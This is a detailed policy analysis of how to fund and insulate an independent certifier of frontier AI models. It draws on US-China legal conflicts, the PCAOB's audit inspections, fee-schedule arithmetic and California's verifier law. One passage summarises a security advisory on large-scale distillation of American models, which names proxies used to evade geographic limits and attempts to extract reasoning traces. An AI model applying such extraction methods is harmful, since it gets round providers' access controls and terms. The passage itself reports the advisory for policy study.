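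The material a certifier sends back to developers may cause more legal trouble than the fees it collects. A useful report would explain how examiners broke a model's safeguards, and it might come with unpublished American test software. Sending either to a company on the Entity List could require an export licence. When Commerce listed Huawei, the IEEE, an engineers' association based in New York, stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after Commerce clarified the rules. Commerce later wrote an exemption that lets companies share some technology with listed firms when working on technical standards. An AI certifier would want an exemption that clearly covered testing too.

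Controls on chips also affect how the certifier could charge. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If fees depended on computing power, a developer that used smuggled chips would have to either omit them from its fee return or reveal that it had them, so revenue would be a safer basis for fees. If a Chinese developer asked the certifier to run its model on the certifier's own advanced chips, the certifier would also have to find out whether that counted as giving a Chinese firm remote access.

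Chinese law restricts information more than money. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A private laboratory probably wouldn't count as foreign law enforcement, but a certifier might if governments enforced its refusals. Companies also need a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and a 2024 revision of the state secrets law added protection for "work secrets", which aren't state secrets but could do harm if they leaked. Officials have wide discretion over whether a model's weights or security plans count as important data or work secrets.

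The hardest legal conflict would come from China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021. It forbids organisations to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue. Suppose the US government put F under full sanctions. If the certifier stopped reviewing F's models, F could sue it in a Chinese court. If it continued, its American staff could be breaking American law. Only an exemption from one of the two governments would resolve the conflict.

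Retaliation can come quickly. On 22 June, about two weeks after the news about Alibaba, China barred exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to ten American companies. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling this a response to the expansion of an American list. The ten companies are mostly in defence and rare earths, and none is a frontier AI developer. A levy on both countries' firms therefore looks lawful for now, but a single order could suddenly stop a firm from paying.

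### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

China's dispute with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a good test of whether payment brings access. Congress created this non-profit regulator in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever the auditors are based. For years Chinese authorities refused to let its inspectors into audit firms in mainland China, citing sovereignty and state secrets. They also blocked inspections in Hong Kong of audits covering mainland businesses. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request some documents for investigations but did not allow regular inspections.

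The PCAOB collected fees from Chinese companies and audit firms throughout this period, but paying them did not lead to its inspectors being let into audit offices in mainland China. Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's budget through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and Chinese companies with American listings owed it too. Chinese audit firms that had registered with the PCAOB also paid annual fees.

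In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December the United States passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban American trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress later shortened the period to two years.

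In August 2022, with the first bans approaching, Chinese regulators signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview staff. Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the PCAOB announced that it had full access. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits it examined.

The agreement was still working in October 2026, when the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing. But China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) notes that Washington has been scrutinising the agreement more closely. According to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026), continued full access remains the key to cooperation, and the American side insists it won't lower its inspection standards in China.

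This is only one dispute, but it supports the claim that paying an inspector doesn't secure access. The fees were in place for years without any effect, and China gave way when its companies were about to lose something valuable. The threat alone may not have been enough, since Chinese regulators also wanted their companies to keep raising money abroad. An American regulator willing to accept less than full access might also have reached an agreement sooner.

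The same threat would be weaker against Chinese AI developers. A company that gives away its model's weights earns little from many of its American users, so it would lose less from a ban than Alibaba would have lost from a delisting. Washington has also used much of its power over chips. It could offer to relax its export controls in return for access, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the second-tier AI chips it can buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own supply. Pressure might work better if it came from several markets where Chinese firms sell paid services.

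Model weights are also more sensitive than audit papers. An auditor's files might reveal a customer list or a government contract, while stolen weights would give a rival the whole product. Open-weight models avoid this problem once they are released, since any examiner can download them without permission. But a certifier would still need the developer's cooperation to review models before release, training runs, or internal use.

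### American models and Britain's testers

The United States, like China, might keep examiners out. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute.

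By 11 October the administration had reversed the policy, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the White House.

The official reason was fairly modest, and a delay is less serious than a ban. But Britain is a close ally, its institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, and no Chinese company pays for its work. If Washington hesitated even there, it would probably be much more reluctant to send an unreleased model to a body that had Chinese staff and took fees from Chinese companies.

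The Next Web also mentions a stricter measure, reported by Bloomberg, in which the US government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A similar order could stop most of an international certifier's examiners from examining a model, whoever paid their salaries. Firm A, the largest American payer in the six-firm example, could then be forbidden to share its model with the certifier, even though it could lawfully pay the $60 million fee.

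### Accusations of copying

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from three American security agencies, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies allege that these companies have taken billions of tokens (small pieces of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The advisory also describes them using proxies to get around geographical restrictions and trying to extract the models' step-by-step reasoning.

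The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale, the evasion and the broken terms of use. They also think the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the work, which is a weaker claim than accusing it of directing the work. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

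The six companies on that list include most of the Chinese firms a certifier would want to charge, so American developers would question sharing a certifier with them. Examiners send a model thousands of difficult requests and keep the answers, and those transcripts could be useful for distillation. A certifier that held transcripts from every American frontier model would be an attractive target for theft. It could ban copying, restrict who sees each set of results and delete transcripts after a fixed period, but American firms would still have to trust the people applying those rules.

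Chinese developers would have reason to worry too. The NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, so a Chinese firm might suspect that an American examiner who found a weakness in its model would tell the NSA before the firm. Hassabis's plan for an American body would involve federal agencies in some tests, which would make that suspicion hard to dispel.

The accusation also makes it harder to set the fee. According to the advisory, companies that distil American models spend less on training. If the certifier based its fee on computing costs, a successful copier would pay less than the company it copied. Suppose B spends $10 billion on computing and E reaches a similar level with $4 billion because it trained on B's outputs. At a rate of 0.05%, B would owe $5 million and E only $2 million. American firms would hate this, though the difference in cost might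 also come from better engineering. Charging on revenue would avoid the problem, at least once E's model sold as well as B's.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have talked about AI throughout 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at the leaders' summit in Beijing in May, the delegations discussed AI guardrails and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. In September they discussed a system for warning each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes those discussions as taking place amid rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

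Presidents Trump and Xi approved the warning channel at their Washington summit later that month and scheduled a separate AI dialogue for November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree*). They signed no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

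Pre-release testing is the part of the talks closest to certification. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mercer (2026) notes in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that China's public summary of the planned dialogue did not list that subject. China may have left it out for brevity, but these accounts do not establish that Beijing has agreed to common tests.

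Even the warning channel lacks a public definition of a reportable incident. Mercer cites Christopher LaRoche's argument that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one. Agreeing on when to refuse a commercial product would be harder, because billions of dollars of sales could depend on it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. These would require much less cooperation than sharing an examiner, but they could give both countries some tests in common.

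### China's own international organisation

China has also founded an international AI body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, two days after Hassabis called for an American-led body. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders and describes it as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

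Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The launch announcements did not describe any power to examine or approve models.

They didn't disclose how WAICO would be funded either, so any account of its finances is a guess. China's economy is more than twice as large as those of the other founders named in those reports combined. If members paid according to national income, China would probably provide most of the money unless the rules capped its share. If China paid voluntarily as the host, WAICO would depend on China even more.

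American developers would be unlikely to accept verdicts from such a body, for much the same reasons Chinese developers would distrust one under American federal oversight. WAICO might still help a certifier by representing countries with no frontier developers, or by accepting test results from elsewhere on their behalf. It also gives Beijing an alternative if the terms of a shared certifier look too American.

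### Four ways to pay

The six-payer certifier needs $200 million a year. Its four American firms pay $150 million and its two Chinese firms pay $50 million. The cost of a political break depends on which side leaves and on how the money reaches the certifier:

| Arrangement | Income lost if the Chinese side leaves | Income lost if the American side leaves | Who examines the models |
|---|---|---|---|
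| Firms pay one body directly | $50 million | $150 million | International staff |
| Governments pay one body, in the same proportions | $50 million | $150 million | International staff |
| Each country pays half into a neutral account | $100 million | $100 million | International staff |
| Two national certifiers recognise each other's results | None for the American certifier | None for the Chinese certifier | Each country's own staff |

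**Direct payment** is the simplest arrangement. If the Chinese firms left, the American firms could restore the budget by paying a third more, raising A's charge from $60 million to $80 million. If the American firms left, the Chinese firms would have to pay four times as much, raising E's charge from $30 million to $120 million. They would almost certainly refuse, and the certifier would have to close or shrink to a quarter of its size. Its managers would know this whenever they had to decide about an American model.

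Paying through governments would remove much of the legal risk. If the United States sanctioned E, Beijing could still send China's $50 million, as it already does with its dues to other international bodies. But a government could then withhold all of its country's fees at once, so a dispute with A that puts $60 million at risk under direct payment could cost the certifier $150 million if Washington took A's side.

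**A neutral account** would hold equal contributions from the two countries, perhaps at a bank in a third country, with trustees who release the money on a fixed schedule. Hostile governments have shared costs equally before. In 1981 the United States and Iran agreed to split the costs of a claims tribunal in The Hague, which kept working for decades while they had no diplomatic relations. But that tribunal settles disputes about money and contracts, and neither country has to show it an unreleased product.

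Equal shares would change the firms' bills a good deal:

| Payer | Original charge | Charge with equal national shares |
|---|---|---|
| A (American) | $60 million | $40 million |
| B (American) | $50 million | $33.3 million |
| C (American) | $20 million | $13.3 million |
| D (American) | $20 million | $13.3 million |
| E (Chinese) | $30 million | $60 million |
| F (Chinese) | $20 million | $40 million |

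Equal shares would reduce the worst possible loss from $150 million to $100 million but double the loss from a Chinese withdrawal. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which side is more likely to leave. If each side had a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, the average loss would be $20 million under either formula. If the Americans had a 10% chance and the Chinese 5%, equal shares would lower the average loss from $17.5 million to $15 million. These probabilities are invented, but America's record of unpaid dues and withdrawals makes it reasonable to assume that the Americans are more likely to leave.

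Chinese firms would object to paying double. The Chinese government could cover the extra $50 million, but it would then provide a quarter of the certifier's budget, and Congress might refuse to let American firms take part. Adding other countries could help. If the United States and China each paid a third and 25 other countries split the rest equally, losing either large country would cost the certifier about $67 million a year, and each of the 25 would pay about $2.7 million a year.

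Negotiators might want the account to release each country's money only when the other country had paid the same amount, so that neither felt exploited. Under that rule, a country that withheld its $100 million would also freeze the other's $100 million, leaving the certifier with nothing. It would be safer to have both countries pay a year in advance and let the certifier spend whatever had arrived.

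**Two national certifiers** would avoid payments across the border. Each country's examiners would see only that country's models, and each country would accept the other's approvals. This option would require the least from both governments. But six payers is already a worryingly small number, and each certifier would have even fewer. The American certifier would have four, with A providing 40% of its income, and the Chinese certifier would have two, with E providing 60%. They would score 0.307 and 0.52 on the concentration index, compared with 0.205 for the joint certifier.

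Two certifiers would also duplicate some work. If tests and tools cost $40 million, the Chinese certifier would have only $10 million of its $50 million left for examining models. Sharing the test software would save money, but if anyone then leaked the tests, a developer could prepare for them more easily.

Mutual recognition also depends on trust in the other country's examiners. The European Commission decided in 2011 that China's system for overseeing auditors was equivalent to Europe's, whereas the United States insisted on sending its own inspectors. The United States and China have agreed to recognise each other's aviation approvals, but they keep the right to disagree. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second fatal crash, while the American regulator still considered it safe. The United States grounded it two days later.

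An AI agreement would need a similar right to refuse, and some way for each side to check the other's work. One way would be for a small joint team to repeat a fifth of each year's tests, since repeat measurements helped to expose false reports in the Gujarat experiment. With 30 models, that would mean six repeat reviews. At the earlier rates of $1 million for labour and $400,000 for computing per review, they would cost $8.4 million, or $4.2 million for each country.

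The team could start with models already on sale to avoid the dispute over unreleased weights. It would find mistakes too late to stop those releases, but each country would learn whether the other's examiners had been lenient. If the results differed greatly for one model, a country could withdraw recognition for that model and keep the rest of the agreement.

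## Fee designs that keep revenue apart from approval decisions

Whether it covers one country or several, a certifier needs a rule for when its fees fall due. That rule can give it a financial reason to approve models, to refuse them, or neither. Take the certifier with six payers and a $200 million budget, and suppose it reviews ten models a year. It could raise the money in four ways:

- an approval fee of $20 million for each model that passes
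- a submission fee of $20 million for each model that a developer hands in
- an annual levy, with the six firms paying the same shares as before ($60 million for A, $50 million for B, and so on)
- the same levy, plus a reserve of one year's budget and a rule, written in advance, that divides a departing firm's share among the others

The table shows the certifier's income under each schedule. The last column applies if A would have submitted three of the ten models and the other seven pass.

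| Schedule | Ten approvals | Seven approvals, three refusals | Only six submissions, all successful | A leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval fee | $200 million | $140 million | $120 million | $140 million |
| Submission fee | $200 million | $200 million | $120 million | $140 million |
| Annual levy | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $140 million |
| Levy with reserve and reallocation | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million, for a time |

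With approval fees, each refusal costs the certifier 10% of its income. Planning for refusals doesn't help, because a certifier that expected to refuse two models in ten would have to charge $25 million per approval, and would collect $250 million if it approved all ten.

Submission fees remove that loss, but they reward the certifier for reviewing the same model twice. If the developers of the three refused models fixed and resubmitted them, the certifier's total fees would rise to $260 million. At the rates assumed earlier, a repeat review would cost only about $1.4 million in labour and computing, because most of the $20 million fee pays for standing costs such as permanent staff, test software and secure premises. The certifier would make about $18.6 million on each repeat. Even if its managers never ordered an unfair refusal, they would have little reason to help developers pass the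 first time. Charging only $1.4 million for a repeat review would remove most of the problem.

An annual levy with a fixed total has neither problem. But if A left, there would still be a $60 million gap, and filling it at once could drive B out too.

A reserve lets the other firms' bills rise gradually. Suppose the rule moves a third of A's share onto the other firms each year, and the reserve covers the rest:

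| Year after A leaves | Other five firms pay | B's bill | Reserve pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $160 million | $57.1 million | $40 million |
| 2 | $180 million | $64.3 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $71.4 million | $0 |

The certifier would spend $60 million of its $200 million reserve and keep all its examiners. A would also gain less from threatening to leave, because everyone would know in advance that the certifier could maintain its budget. But the reserve would only delay the fee increase for B, which would still pay 43% more by the third year and might then leave too.

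Somebody also has to fill the reserve. Saving $40 million a year for five years would raise every bill by 20%, and the certifier would be most vulnerable in its first years, when developers were still deciding whether to take it seriously. Governments or foundations could fill the reserve more cheaply than they could cover running costs, because they would pay only once.

### What should trigger a payment

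Release seems the natural time to charge a developer, because it is public and the model is about to earn money. Two events in autumn 2026 show how a release fee would affect a certifier's income.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). A certifier that charged on release would have lost $20 million because the developer was careful. If its examiners had received the model 30 days before the planned date, they might also have done much of the work without being paid. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, but the certifier could not have counted on that when budgeting in September.

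Google's releases would have caused the opposite problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reports in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Four fees would have brought in $80 million, or 40% of the certifier's annual budget. At that pace, Google alone would release about 30 models a year and owe nearly $600 million. It could reasonably argue that Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon were versions of one model and that it owed only one fee for them. The certifier would then have to decide what counts as a new model, when $40 million of its own income depended on the decision.

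Even a release date can be unclear. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October, when only selected users had access to it. And a developer that kept its best model for internal use would owe nothing.

A fee on training runs would cover internal models, but it would reward developers for splitting runs or under-reporting them. Suppose the fee were $20 million for every run above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that needs 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations could stop halfway, save the model, and call the second half a new run, which would keep both halves below the threshold. The certifier could respond by adding up all the computing used for a model, but developers also train models on the outputs of earlier ones, and it is hard to say how much of the earlier computing should count.

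A fee proportional to computing would make splitting pointless, but it would make under-reporting more attractive. At $1 million per 10²⁵ operations, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would cost $50 million, and a developer that under-reported it by a fifth would save $10 million. Auditors could check the developer's report against cloud invoices and electricity records.

It would be simpler to charge a company for being a frontier developer, whether or not it trains or releases anything that year. The certifier would still need to find out about models to review them, but its income wouldn't depend on finding them. It could then review a model whenever safety requires, including when a company uses the model internally.

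Such a levy needs a date for deciding who owes it. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, uses a "calculation date". According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a listed company owes the whole year's fee if it leaves the stock market after that date and nothing if it leaves before. A few well-timed departures hardly matter when there are thousands of payers. An AI certifier with only six payers would do better to charge any company that was a frontier developer at any time in the previous 12 months.

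If developers paid only a levy, extra reviews would be free, and Google could submit 30 small variants a year. Charging $1.4 million per review, whatever the verdict, would discourage this without giving the certifier a profit. Ten reviews would raise $14 million, or 7% of the budget, and the levy would supply the other $186 million.

### How America pays for audit inspections

The PCAOB goes further than any of these schedules by taking most of its money from listed companies instead of the audit firms it inspects. It subtracts the audit firms' fees from its budget and collects the rest as an "accounting support fee" (SEC, 2011).

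A company's share of the fee is its average monthly market value over the previous calendar year, divided by the total for all payers. Companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing. Investment companies pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and the formula counts a tenth of their value. For example, if the total in the formula were a hypothetical $60 trillion, a company worth $300 billion would owe 0.5% of the fee.

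In 2026 that would be about $1.4 million. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, of which the support fee covers $306 million (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Listed companies and funds owe $280.3 million of the fee, and stockbrokers, whose auditors the PCAOB also inspects, owe $25.7 million.

The PCAOB depends little on any single payer. PLANSPONSOR's *PCAOB Begins Mailing Out Bills* reports that the first invoices went to about 5,200 listed companies and 3,300 investment companies. According to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*, the 1,000 largest equity issuers owed 87% of the total, an average of less than 0.1% each, while almost two thirds of all payers owed $1,000 or less. Each company owes a share of a fixed sum, so if one leaves the market, the others cover its share the next year without any negotiation.

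The PCAOB enforces payment of its fee through auditors, who may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts until they have checked that the company has no overdue fee. A company that refused to pay would soon be unable to file proper accounts. However, a company that disputes its bill can still get its opinion, and one that urgently needs to file can use a single short exception. Unpaid fees accrue interest at 6% a year. PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* adds that non-payment breaks the law and that the board may report it to the SEC.

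An audit firm that dislikes an inspection can't retaliate by withholding the support fee, because listed companies owe the fee. Those companies could in theory object on their auditor's behalf, but few would risk their accounts over somebody else's inspection. They still have some reason to want a cheaper and gentler PCAOB, because stricter inspections probably make audits more expensive.

The PCAOB depends more heavily on the SEC, which must approve its budget and fee every year. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the SEC gave guidance on the 2026 budget, reviewed a preliminary version, and responded in November 2025, all before the PCAOB's board adopted the budget in December. The order also records that the White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, even though companies fund it. In 2026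 the cut holds back $20.6 million until the following year.

In January 2026, the SEC used its power over the PCAOB's budget to approve a 9.4% cut in spending, along with cuts of 52% in the chairman's pay and 42% in other board members' pay. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, the SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), said that the support fee "functions as a tax on public companies" and presented the cuts as fiscal discipline. He had already voted against a PCAOB budget in 2007 over high salaries. In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The board's budget for 2027 is lower again, at $350 million, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

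None of this shows that anybody wanted lenient inspections, and regulators can waste money. But the fee formula protects the PCAOB only from its thousands of payers, not from the body that sets the total.

### Who could pay for AI reviews

An AI certifier would need funding from organizations whose products it doesn't examine but that depend on frontier models, as investors and listed companies depend on audits. Cloud providers, chip buyers and large customers are the obvious candidates.

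Cloud providers would be easy to bill, but the biggest ones have their own stakes in frontier models, and there are so few that the certifier would still depend on about six payers.

Charging chip buyers would spread the fee across more companies. If manufacturers sold ten million advanced chips a year, a surcharge of $20 each would raise $200 million, and a few manufacturers could collect it all. A bank or carmaker that bought chips would have no reason to care whether OpenAI's next model was certified. But it might well object to paying, and the companies that build data centres for frontier models would still pay the most. A surcharge collected only by American manufacturers would also not cover chips from Chinese manufacturers.

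**Large customers** most resemble the listed companies in the PCAOB's system. They could owe a share of the budget in proportion to their spending on frontier models the previous year. Developers would know the amounts from their invoices, and the law could forbid them to serve a customer whose fee was overdue, much as it stops an auditor from signing. If 5,000 customers paid and the top 1,000 supplied 87% of the money, as in the PCAOB's early years, those 1,000 would each owe $174,000 on average. A hospital group that spends tens of millions on AI could pay that without much trouble.

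Customers would also gain from accurate verdicts, since they suffer when a model fails. They wouldn't always want strict reviews, because a company that has built its business on one developer's models may want the next version quickly. But no customer could reduce the certifier's budget by complaining. Customers of public models would also pay for reviews of internal models they will never use, which is fair only if those reviews protect the public as a whole.

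A levy on customers would be politically difficult. Charging developers can plausibly be justified because they create the risk, but customers would see a new tax on a product they already pay for. Making foreign customers pay would require laws in their own countries. Developers would probably also tell their customers whom to blame for the extra charge. Splitting the levy equally between developers and customers might be easier to pass. In the six-firm example, this would reduce A's share of the total from 30% to 15%.

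### Safeguards for the budget

A fee formula prevents officials from charging a developer more after a quarrel or less as a favour. To avoid the PCAOB's problem, the formula would have to set the total budget as well as each payer's share. The founders could set the first budget at $200 million and add inflation plus $1.4 million for every review above ten. With 3% inflation and 30 reviews, the next budget would be $234 million, and nobody would have to approve it. But the cost of testing AI could change much faster than inflation, so the formula would need revising every few years, and developers could then bargain over it, as drug companies do over their fees.

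**A separate fee-setting board** could stop a finance director from reminding examiners, in the week of a verdict, that A's payment is due. But with only six payers, the whole staff would still know roughly what A contributes, and whoever runs the organisation would still worry about next year's budget. The founders could give the head of reviews a single fixed term, with a salary and a review budget that nobody could cut before it ended. Given what happened to pay at the PCAOB, it would be unwise to leave salaries unprotected.

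A cap on each payer's share limits the damage if one leaves, but six firms can't cover the whole budget if the cap is below 16.7%, the share each would pay if they split it equally. At a 10% cap, the level that some professions treat as a threat to an auditor's independence, the six firms could supply at most $120 million of a $200 million budget. The other $80 million would have to come from customers, governments or an endowment.

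A 20% cap would work arithmetically. A and B would pay $40 million each instead of $60 million and $50 million, and the other four would make up the difference:

| Payer | Original charge | Charge with a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | $40 million |
| B | $50 million | $40 million |
| C | $20 million | $26.7 million |
| D | $20 million | $26.7 million |
| E | $30 million | $40 million |
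| F | $20 million | $26.7 million |

The largest possible loss from one departure would fall from $60 million to $40 million, and the concentration index from 0.205 to 0.173. But E would pay as much as A despite having half the fee base. The cap would in effect give the biggest developers a discount paid for by their smaller competitors, so it makes sense only if another source of money covers the gap.

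Keeping fines out of the certifier's budget, as FINRA does, removes a temptation to look for violations. That temptation could be large, since a $1.5 billion fine, like the European one calculated earlier, would fund the certifier for seven and a half years. The founders could send fines to victims or to research that the certifier doesn't control. If the money went to member governments, they might start to favour refusing foreign models, especially if they divided it among themselves.

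### Safeguards for the examiners

Pooled funds matter most if the certifier hires outside teams instead of using its own staff. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic calls for government money or "arranging pooled funding" so that evaluators stay financially independent of any given developer, as quoted in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. That wording leaves open whether evaluators would still depend on developers as a group. Koivula and Tlaie note that competitors who pool money may run into antitrust law, which is one reason they want an independent non-profit to manage it.

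Random assignment stops developers from choosing their examiners and managers from sending lenient teams to developers that pay large fees. It works less well when there are few teams. Suppose the certifier has 50 technical examiners in five teams of ten. If developer A submits three models a year and a computer randomly picks a team for each, there is a 52% chance that A will get the same team more than once that year. Within two years, A would probably know most of the examiners. The certifier could bar teams from examining the same developer twice in a year, but it would then sometimes have to send a team that knew less about the kind of model under review.

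Conflicts of interest leave even fewer teams to choose from. If two of the five teams had members who had recently worked at A, only three would be available for A's models.

**Repeat checks** catch lenient reviews and seem to have helped make Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. Repeating two of the ten reviews each year would cost $2.8 million, or 1.4% of the budget. A lenient review would have a 20% chance of being repeated, and a team that was lenient five times would have a 67% chance of having at least one of those reviews repeated. The team repeating a review should ideally work for another organization, such as a national testing institute, because colleagues may not want to embarrass each other. A single mismatch wouldn't prove much about a team, but it would be hard for a team to justify verdicts that were nearly always more lenient than the repeat results.

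Limits on job moves address an incentive that no fee schedule can remove. An examiner who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on its model even if the developer pays the certifier nothing. Strong limits are hard to pass, as California recently showed with AB 1405, a law on AI auditors. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only stops them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while they are taking part in the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so they could start job talks soon after the audit ends. It also bans audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which could cover some recent employees.

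A longer ban could make hiring harder, because people who can test frontier models are scarce and may refuse a job that closes off their best-paid options. The certifier could pay departing examiners to wait. If five left each year and each received $400,000 for a year's delay, the certifier would spend $2 million a year, or 1% of its budget. It would be harder to stop an examiner from hoping for a job at A in two years.

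If the certifier published its refusals, it couldn't quietly reverse one after a call from a developer or a minister, and outsiders could check whether large payers were refused less often than small ones. With ten reviews a year, outsiders would need several years of results to see a pattern. Some details would have to stay secret, since a report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could be dangerous.

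Developers could also avoid a published refusal by withdrawing a model when the tests went badly. The certifier should therefore publish every submission and withdrawal, with dates. That might embarrass a developer that had withdrawn a model for a good reason, as OpenAI apparently did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a short public explanation would usually be enough to address this.

### California's rules for paid verifiers

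SB 813, the California bill on independent verification organisations, became law on 9 September 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it together with AB 1405, which requires a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian standard. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The final law gives that work to the existing Government Operations Agency, which must publish its criteria for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028.

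Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but may not accept terms that make any payment, or its amount, depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether a verifier manages its conflicts of interest, does not depend on the company for operations or management, and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control. It must write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers, on grounds that may include conflicts of interest.

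These rules ban approval fees but do not address most of the other problems. The developer still chooses its verifier and can hire a different one next time. The law does not cap the share of a verifier's income that may come from one client, so a small verifier could depend almost entirely on OpenAI's fees. It also does not expressly ban a verifier from selling advice to the same client, although the agency could treat that as a conflict of interest.

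The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, confirms in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that using a verifier is also voluntary. The law does give developers one reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under the agency's standards is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer will therefore presumably prefer a verifier whose report would help it in court.

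Making audits compulsory wouldn't fix this by itself. In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have them hire a licensed verifier twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the developer hires the auditor under both bills, and nothing in the committee's description would stop a developer from looking for a lenient one. The agency that registers or licenses auditors could instead assign them at random and collect the fee itself.

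California's verifiers will each have to send the agency and the legislature an annual report that includes any changes in funding sources that bear on their independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so no report will appear before 2029 if the agency takes until its 2028 deadline to publish the criteria.
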